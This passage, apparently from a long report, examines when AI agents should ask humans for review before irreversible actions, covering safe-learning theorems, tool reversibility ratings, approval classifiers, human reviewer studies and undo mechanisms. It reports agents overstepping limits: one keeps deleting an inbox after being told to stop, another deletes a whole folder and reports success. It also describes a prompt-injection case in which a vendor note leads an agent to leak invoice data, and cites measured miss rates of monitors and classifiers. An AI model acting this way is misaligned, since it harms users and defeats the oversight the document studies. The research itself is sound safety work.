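As an agent gets better, p falls, and at some point review costs more than it saves. For the $50,000 contract and the nine-minute review, this happens when p drops below 0.13%. It is hard to know when p is that low, because ruling out rare errors takes many error-free cases. For 95% confidence, Lijo puts the number at about three divided by the error rate, which here means 2,250 thoroughly checked contracts with no errors. At two contracts a month, that would take 94 years.

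Factories have had a similar problem, even though they have far more data. Deming aimed to improve production until full inspection became unnecessary, but Papadakis reports that several manufacturers hadn't managed this after a long time and would have to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

An experienced buyer doesn't need 2,250 contracts, because they can apply what they learned from one contract to similar ones and ask a colleague about anything unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) investigates whether an agent can do the same with a mathematical guarantee.

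In their model, the agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

This is the same calculation as for the 960 steps, where multiplying the payoffs of 0.999 gave 38%. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor.

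The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds. Their aim is stricter than Christiano's for low-stakes decisions, because the total chance of catastrophe has to shrink, not just the average loss per decision.

The agent can learn from similar cases only if they have similar answers. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. They assume that if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in another situation, x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's chance in x by at most K times the distance between x and x′, for some constant K.

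### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 in the general case if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one doesn't help the agent choose in the other sections. There are more sections than the agent can ask about, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, because local generalization limits the harm, but the agent guesses wrong so often that the small risks add up.

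Suppose there are a million rounds, 31,623 sections and 1,000 questions, with K = 1. Each wrong guess carries at most a 0.0016% risk of catastrophe, but the agent has only about a 2% chance of getting through all the rounds.

This is a worst case, and few real jobs are so irregular, but it shows that a safe mentor and a small risk per step aren't enough. The mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern the agent can learn from a limited number of examples.

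### When asking works

The positive theorem adds that requirement. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must not be too complex. Plaut and colleagues allow two versions of this condition:

- The set has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many situations its policies can label in every possible way. The situations must also be fairly spread out, so that no small group of them is too likely to come up.
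- The set has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure. The situations can then arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor what to do at random times, and shifts weight away from policies that disagree with the answers. Before following a policy's suggestion, it checks whether the mentor has ever taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. Adjusting the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

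When n features describe a situation and the range of situations is fixed, the regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of questions is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks therefore approach zero as T grows. The theorem applies to two possible actions, such as signing or not signing, and Plaut and colleagues extend it to larger sets of actions.

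The 2024 model is simpler than most real work in two ways. Its agent only has to avoid catastrophe, not achieve anything, and the agent's performance is compared with the mentor's in the same situations, even if a better choice earlier would have led to better ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both simplifications. Its agent earns rewards, its actions determine which situations come next, some situations are impossible to leave, and nobody resets it. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between two doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell which is which without asking for help.

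In this version, regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same place and follows its own path, so an agent that takes the wrong door adds to its regret in every later round. The main theorem shows that regret and the number of questions can both be kept to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so both approach zero as a share of T as T grows. The proof shows that any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also stays in situations nearly as good as the mentor's.

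The guarantee becomes very weak as the number of features grows. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with a million rounds would ask in about 3% of them when one feature describes each situation, 53% when there are ten, and 93% when there are 100. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when there are many features and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

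### Which assumptions could a firm meet?

| Assumption | Could the purchasing firm meet it? |
|---|---|
| The mentor always answers before the agent acts | Yes for most contracts, but not for payments that must go out in seconds |
| The mentor is almost always safe | Only if the manager rarely makes the same mistakes |
| Similar situations have similar answers | Mostly for repeat orders, but not when one clause can change a whole contract |
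| The agent can tell how unfamiliar a situation is | Not reliably |
| The agent knows a simple enough set of policies that includes the mentor's | Perhaps for written purchasing rules, but not for a manager's general judgement |
| The agent can observe everything relevant | Often not, since a supplier may hide its debts |
| The agent never needs to observe the risk of catastrophe | Yes |

The similarity assumption is less demanding than it looks. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at a diameter of 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would look almost the same but need different treatment. They argue that a good description of the situation would place the two far apart, and that the agent needs only to measure distances, without knowing the description itself. But it must measure them perfectly, and they acknowledge that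 recognising unfamiliar cases is a major open problem. The agent would face the same difficulty with two contracts that differ by the word "not".

A firm comes closest to meeting the assumptions when it buys standard goods from known suppliers. It places thousands of these orders, and a few features, such as price, quantity and delivery date, describe most of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, and a firm with years of approved orders already has such a set. Long supply agreements have few examples and hundreds of relevant details, so the theorems give the firm no reason to stop reviewing them.

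In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove a guarantee without measuring similarity. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible to receive a very large negative one. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever it predicts too poor an outcome, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that a mentor will trigger any dangerous event with a sufficiently simple description before the agent does on its own. These results don't depend on the number of features. But the agent relies on an ideal form of reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly, and unlike Plaut's agent, it has to observe its rewards.

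### Do today's agents know when to ask?

Language-model agents don't run these algorithms, but they can stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Agents have done worse in tests of whether they ask at the right moment.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could discover the gaps only by starting work, and could then ask a simulated colleague about them. With all the information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67–91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 1–39%. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller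 model by rewarding relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on.

For irreversible steps, an agent must also ask before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that one contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The best model handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled before finding that no suitable seat was available, then reported this to the user, who no longer had a flight.

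An agent could instead apply the review rule on its own and ask for a review whenever it expects the review to be worth the cost. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops such a method, in which a weaker model estimates its own chance of success and passes the task to a stronger one when that seems better. This works only if the weaker model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the purchasing agent estimates a 0.1% chance that its $50,000 contract is bad, when the true chance is 1%. It will value a review at $30, less than the $40 cost, and sign without asking, although the review was worth $300.

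## Can software or a human reviewer pick out the irreversible mistake in time?

An agent that wrongly believes a contract is sound won't ask for a review, so other software or a person has to pick out the steps that need one. Software can check every call in seconds, but it has to work out what the call will do. A person may understand the business better, but has to notice one bad request among many good ones.

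### Rating tools in advance

The five classes in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme each come with a suggested policy. The examples here are for the purchasing agent:

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a price list | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing an internal draft after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
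| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or an unknown amount of effort | Changing who can open a folder | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending bid prices to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

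A tool's class normally reflects its worst possible effect. A rule can lower the class for a call whose details fit a narrow, harmless pattern. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from AI, classing 62% as "no effect" and 21.5% as "irreversible". Developers already label many tools with terms such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels (24.5%), the developer's labels implied a different class from the draft rating. Where the two differed, the developers' labels were usually stricter, but for 20 tools they would have let an agent proceed without the approval that the draft ratings required. The labels also can't show that someone could make up for an action at a known cost.

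The draft ratings may be wrong too. Sufi rated 148 of the tools again and agreed exactly with the draft on only 75 (50.7%), giving 67 a more severe class and six a milder one. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches, so this was not an independent check. The sample also included every tool in classes R1 and R2, which probably depend most on judgement. Some of the disagreement was about who would have to undo an action and whether an outsider might see it first. Both differ from firm to firm, so a firm can't simply copy someone else's ratings.

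An AI model can also do the labelling. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model sort tools by consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, based only on their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan used these labels to simulate a ban on each kind of action, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. The model also rated ten difficult tools ten times each, and its action labels for five of them varied.

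### What the ratings would have caught

To see what their ratings would do in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained malicious instructions planted for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those 47 they could identify the call that did the damage.

A simple rule that requires approval before every change would have paused 18 of the 29 calls. The paper's own software, which becomes stricter about sending data once the agent has read any, would have paused all 29. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. But it would have caught the other 11 calls only because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak.

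Both rules produce many requests for approval. The software would have requested approval for about 22% of the calls in the runs without an attack. At that rate, the purchasing agent's 10,000 calls a month would produce about 2,200 requests, although only about 80 of the calls are irreversible. A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have produced 43% fewer requests but stopped just nine of the 29 harmful calls. The replay can't show what would have happened after each request, because nobody approved or refused any of them.

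A rating such as "restorable" is reliable only if the method of restoring works. Besides the case where restoring files erased a second writer's work, Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, which records successive versions of a project's files. After an agent saved a version and a colleague saved a newer one, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. When the agent had saved partway through merging two versions, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

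Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered it from an editor with formatting, so "close tab" has no single correct rating. They chose these small tests on made-up files to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. They also didn't measure whether the ratings reduce real harm.

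### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the fixed rating with a search. A person first records how someone could undo the effect of each tool. Before the agent changes anything, the program works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for a way to undo each one. An undo that involves some loss gets the score

w × (1 − l)

where w is the person's confidence in the record and l is the weight given to the loss, such as a cancellation fee. An exact undo has no loss term. If a call uses something up or reaches an outsider, the score is zero. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

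Suppose the purchasing agent tries to place an order that the firm can cancel, with w = 0.95 and l = 0.1. The score is 0.855, so POLAR allows the order. If the same sequence includes an email to the supplier, the score falls to zero and POLAR blocks the sequence. POLAR doesn't test whether the undo would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three simulated customer service jobs, for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Compared with no check, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and job. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) on the airline tasks, but the scores of the two strongest models fell by more than 0.2 on the shop tasks. They also compared POLAR with an AI critic that reads the conversation and judges each proposed change. POLAR scored higher than the critic with all six models on the airline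 tasks and lower in ten of the other 12 combinations, though many of the differences were small.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. For one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many of the recorded undo steps that POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. This would make sense if the right response in many airline tasks is to leave the booking alone. In the shop, the calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which the customer may well have wanted. A step can be irreversible and still be what the user asked for, so a test of reversibility can at best pick out steps to check for mistakes.

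### What a single call doesn't reveal

A reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do by reading it. For example, programmers often use a standard command to clear out old build files and compile a program again. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could be only temporary files or the entire source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks like this for *Shall We Approve?*. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one of them the command does hidden damage.

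An AI approver that read the whole conversation blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous versions still ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the approver a short report of what had happened, false blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. With only a prediction of the effects, harm fell to 3.9% but false blocks stayed at 61.8%, so the approver needed evidence of the actual effects to avoid blocking harmless commands.

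Trying a command in an isolated copy first works when the command's effects stay inside the copy. The copy has no network connection, so the approver can see that a program tried to send data but not what the recipient would have done with it. A contract can't be tried out in a comparable way, because whether it is good or bad depends on what the supplier does later.

In other cases each call is harmless and only the sequence does damage. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the full invoice data into a report. It then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name looks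 ordinary. Rating the email "irreversible" would at least bring it to a reviewer, but the rating wouldn't show what was wrong with it.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's instructions. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its memory of those steps. When the monitor could also block calls, one agent carried out harmful actions in 5% of the runs with an attack, down from 43%, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. These figures assume a complete record of the agent's actions. When some records were missing, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

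### An AI classifier as the reviewer

Coding agents increasingly rely on an AI classifier to approve their steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that judges commands before they run. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

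Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

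Outside tests are less favourable. On Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden damage, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own version may do better. But the command that starts a program still wouldn't show a different model what the program contains.

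A classifier may also give different answers to the same question. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, runs its test cases repeatedly to check for this. If its classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, the company usually concludes that the rules it gave the classifier were too vague.

### How often do people check?

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, based on a sample of 998,481 calls by its customers' agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. In the cases Anthropic could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. That figure also includes looser kinds of involvement than approving a step, and it doesn't show whether anyone checked the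 irreversible 0.8%.

The 0.8% figure is sensitive to small classification errors. If Claude mistook just one reversible call in 200 for an irreversible one, those mistakes would account for more than half of the total. The study also looked at each call separately, so it would have missed harm that builds up over several steps. The 0.8% is not directly comparable with Waghmare and Sufi's 21.5%, which is a share of the tools available, because an agent may rarely use most of those tools.

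Anthropic's study of Claude Code users found that people approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 97% of its requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

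That month Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users. By November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damaged files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to stop asking for approval. In 31, the agent had asked, but the request showed only a command, not what it would do to the files. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often review prevents damage.

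### How many mistakes do people catch?

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise. Partway through, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

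The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the decline over a session is striking. For the $50,000 contract, a $40 review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 8% of bad contracts. A reviewer with the testers' catch rates would be worth paying at the start of the session but not after 50 requests.

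Adding these testers to the classifier would hardly have helped. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, up from 89% for auto mode alone. A second reviewer who only clicks through adds cost and delay but little protection.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

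People did much better in a study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
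| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, a reviewer shown the last kind of prompt reads that the agent built the attachment from the full invoice data and is about to send it to the auditor. Stating the combined effect seems to help, but with 20 people per prompt, the improvement over the full log could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. For violations that ran through several intermediate steps, people approved seven of 30 with either of the fuller prompts.

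Even with the shortest prompt, people caught 45% of the bad requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed in many ways, but one obvious reason for the higher rate is that bad requests were common. Someone who finds a problem in every second request will keep looking, while a manager whose agent proposes one bad contract in 100 has much less reason to stay alert. Anthropic's figure may therefore be the better guide to routine approvals.

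### Do agents ask before they act?

An agent that asked for approval only before risky steps would spare people most of these requests, but telling it to do so isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, according to Anthropic. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%).

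An agent may need information, such as which of two reports the user means, or consent, such as permission to delete a report for good. *DelegationBench* (2026) scores the two separately because they call for different remedies. Three computer science students judged its 156 scenarios, and a majority thought the agent should get approval in 71 and act without asking in 69. The students didn't expect an agent to ask every time, so one that did would also be failing.

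Some agents recognise a problem but raise it too late. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a request to cancel something could refer to more than one record. In 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match only in its final message to the user, although it had the information it needed to ask first.

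Other agents don't seem to notice that anything is unusual. In a case from Liu and colleagues, the instructions to Gemini 3 Flash began with copying a single file to an archive and escalated to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The agent deleted it all and reported success. A check of whether the agent had followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong, but a careful assistant would have asked the user to confirm the deletion first.

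### Would fewer prompts work better?

One common explanation for why people approve dangerous steps is that they tire of frequent requests and stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If fatigue is the main problem, software should ask less often and save people's attention for the steps that matter. The other common explanation is that people can't judge the request even when they read it, in which case asking less often won't help.

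Yan tested the first idea with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or block every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model chose ten actions to ask about, including all seven unrequested ones, which is close to the best possible selection. This group blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the first group.

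A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time, which left most of the decisions for later. They blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Yan's results don't establish why. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but some of the third group also joined after random assignment had ended.

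Yan's study shows that choosing the right steps to ask about isn't enough. It doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because a session of 18 actions is probably too short to produce much of it. Some participants may also have been happy to have the lounge pass. Participants in general were more careful about steps that are harder to undo. In the group asked to approve every action, 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels and 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, while 88% allowed a phone call to the airport.

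An agent that asks the user to check its work only once, at the end of the task, asks too rarely. Seven of the eight participants in an early study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were dissatisfied with this approach, partly because an early error could waste all the work that followed. A check at the end also comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Anthropic's testers got worse as the requests piled up, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers got better when the prompt gave them the facts. A firm therefore needs to ask people less often and give them more facts each time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether the user could recover from the action. The five reversibility classes might be useful for this, even if they are too crude to decide anything by themselves. Despite its testers'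 poor results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the results if people review a few such changes carefully and leave routine commands to the classifier.

The purchasing firm could manage this. Its 80 irreversible calls a month come to about four per working day, and a manager could spend several minutes on each. If the firm instead asked about every call that Waghmare and Sufi's software would flag, the manager would face about 100 requests a day. By midday, the manager would have had as many requests as the testers who were catching one dangerous command in 20.

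## Can the step be made reversible instead?

A firm can manage four careful reviews a day, but it would need fewer if it could undo more of its agent's mistakes. It could let the agent act, check what happened and reverse whatever went wrong. The firm would then keep most of the time savings that come from judging the agent by its results.

The contract in the review calculation has a 1% chance of being bad, which would lose the firm $50,000, so the expected loss is $500. A nine-minute review costs $40 and reduces the expected loss to $200, for a total of $240. The supplier might instead accept a clause that lets the firm leave within 30 days for $5,000. If the firm notices every bad contract in time, its expected loss is $50 without a review. The clause is then better than the review as long as the supplier charges less than $190 for it.

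But the firm has to notice the mistake within the 30 days. If it does so for a share v of bad contracts, its expected loss is

1% × (v × $5,000 + (1 − v) × $50,000)

Even a free clause is therefore worse than the review unless v is above about 58%. A firm that relies on quarterly figures would notice only about a third of bad contracts in time. To benefit from the clause, it has to check each contract within the month. By then it may at least know whether the first delivery arrived.

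### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach with language-model agents. They argue that people can usually judge an outcome more easily than the code that will produce it, but accept that checking the process may be preferable for some work, such as an audit report.

GoEX is a program that carries out an agent's actions and lets the user keep or undo them. For databases, it offers two methods. It can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which guarantees that the old data can be restored but slows the database down. Or it can make the change immediately and have a language model write a command to reverse it, which is more convenient when many people use the database but may not work. GoEX can test this command on a small stand-in database, but the model also designs the stand-in, so it may leave out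 a detail that would make the undo fail.

Nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed. For such actions, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. An agent asked to send a Slack message gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank, though it could still message the wrong person. Patil and colleagues describe the design but report no measurements of how well it works.

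Few researchers have built anything similar since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

### Ways to make a step reversible

Delayed deletion is the simplest method. When the agent deletes a file, the software moves it to a separate store and keeps it there for, say, 30 days. The agent must not have permission to empty that store, or it could destroy the backup along with the original, as happened at PocketOS. The copy must also exist before the original is deleted. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a tool can get a milder rating for having a backup only if the software confirms the backup before each call.

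An agent can also rehearse its changes on a copy. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a shadow copy of the user's files while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software then checks the whole sequence, including where the content of each message came from, and either applies the edits and sends the messages or discards them all. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is ordinary, but the summary may reveal the key. In a test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Once Cordon sends a message, the firm can only try to make up for any harm it causes.

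An outbox therefore delays an email without making it reversible. If someone must approve the email before it leaves, this is prior review in batches. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes putting such a layer between agents and every service they use, so that emails become drafts and meetings become tentative. miclchen roughly estimates that a person could check 20 routine actions in two to five minutes, or 6 to 15 seconds each. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who took about 16 seconds per request approved 55% of the bad ones.

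A holding period can also end automatically, so the step goes ahead unless someone objects. Gmail's "undo send" works this way and lasts up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for someone who has just spotted a typo, but not for a manager who doesn't know the agent has sent anything.

Payments offer better options, because money is replaceable. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The $20,000 advance payment to a new supplier had a 20% chance of being a mistake that a reviewer could hardly ever spot. With escrow, nobody has to spot it beforehand, because it will become clear whether the supplier delivers. If escrow gets the money back in nine out of ten such failures, the expected loss falls from $4,000 to $400. The buyer still bears the cost of defects that appear after the money is released, and of production lost while waiting for goods that never come.

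A spending cap limits how much can go wrong before someone checks, although it doesn't undo anything. If the agent can spend $2,000 a day and a manager looks at the orders every evening, it can waste at most $2,000 before the firm corrects it. Staged release applies the same idea to other steps. If an agent has to send a new price list to 1% of customers first and wait a day for complaints, a wrong list will mislead far fewer people, although those customers will still have seen the wrong prices.

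### Preparing an undo for every step

Some steps are useful only together. Suppose the agent orders a packing machine, books a crane to lift it into the building and then can't find an installer. Database researchers proposed a method for such cases in 1987, called a saga. It pairs each step T with a compensating action C, prepared in advance, that cancels the step as far as possible. If the third step fails, the software cancels the earlier ones in reverse order:

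T₁, T₂, (T₃ fails), C₂, C₁

Here it cancels the crane and then the machine. If the cancellation fees are $300 and $500, the failed attempt costs $800. But a compensating action sometimes restores the earlier state completely, as a free cancellation does.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Germany, and each booking has a cancellation ready. SagaLLM also keeps a record of completed steps outside the models, because the models can lose track of them. In one test, DeepSeek R1 had to revise a plan for a driver collecting wedding guests after a traffic alert at 1 p.m. Its new plan had the driver set off for the airport after the alert, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its completed steps can't determine which ones to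 cancel.

The tests were four planning puzzles. Chang and Geng compared the plans qualitatively and made no real bookings, so their results don't show how often cancellations succeed or what they cost. GPT-o1 also found a workable response to the traffic alert without SagaLLM.

A prepared cancellation doesn't help when a step cannot be cancelled, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays such steps instead. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the reservations immediately and holds the confirmation email until all of them have succeeded. In one test, it held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. In another, the researchers made 30% of an agent's calls fail while it served customers of a simulated shop. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) and left no stray effects, while most alternatives completed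 0–7%. Restarting from a saved point did about as well, at 53%.

These results depend on someone having labelled each tool correctly. Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is a good idea, although a firm can add its own check. This kind of software doesn't undo a harmful step if the step succeeded. If the purchasing agent places an order and then emails one bidder's prices to another, every step has succeeded, so Atomix would send the email.

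### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services and reverses its own failed repairs. It consists of four agents, which detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair of at most 20 commands and, if necessary, undo the repair. A severity score measures the state of the service:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

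The weights w are positive. STRATUS keeps a repair if μ has not risen, and otherwise returns the service to its earlier state. For example, if installing a faulty software version raises μ from 15 to 30, STRATUS restores the old version and μ returns to 15. STRATUS also rejects destructive commands that it could not undo, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

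With GPT-4o as the model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in one benchmark. It solved two (15.4%) when it had only one attempt at each problem, and three (23.1%) when it could try again but did not undo the failed attempt first. Thirteen problems are too few to measure the benefit of undoing precisely, but it plausibly helps because each new attempt starts from a service that the previous ones have not damaged. The full version took nearly 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. On a second benchmark it solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, whereas many real faults would persist.

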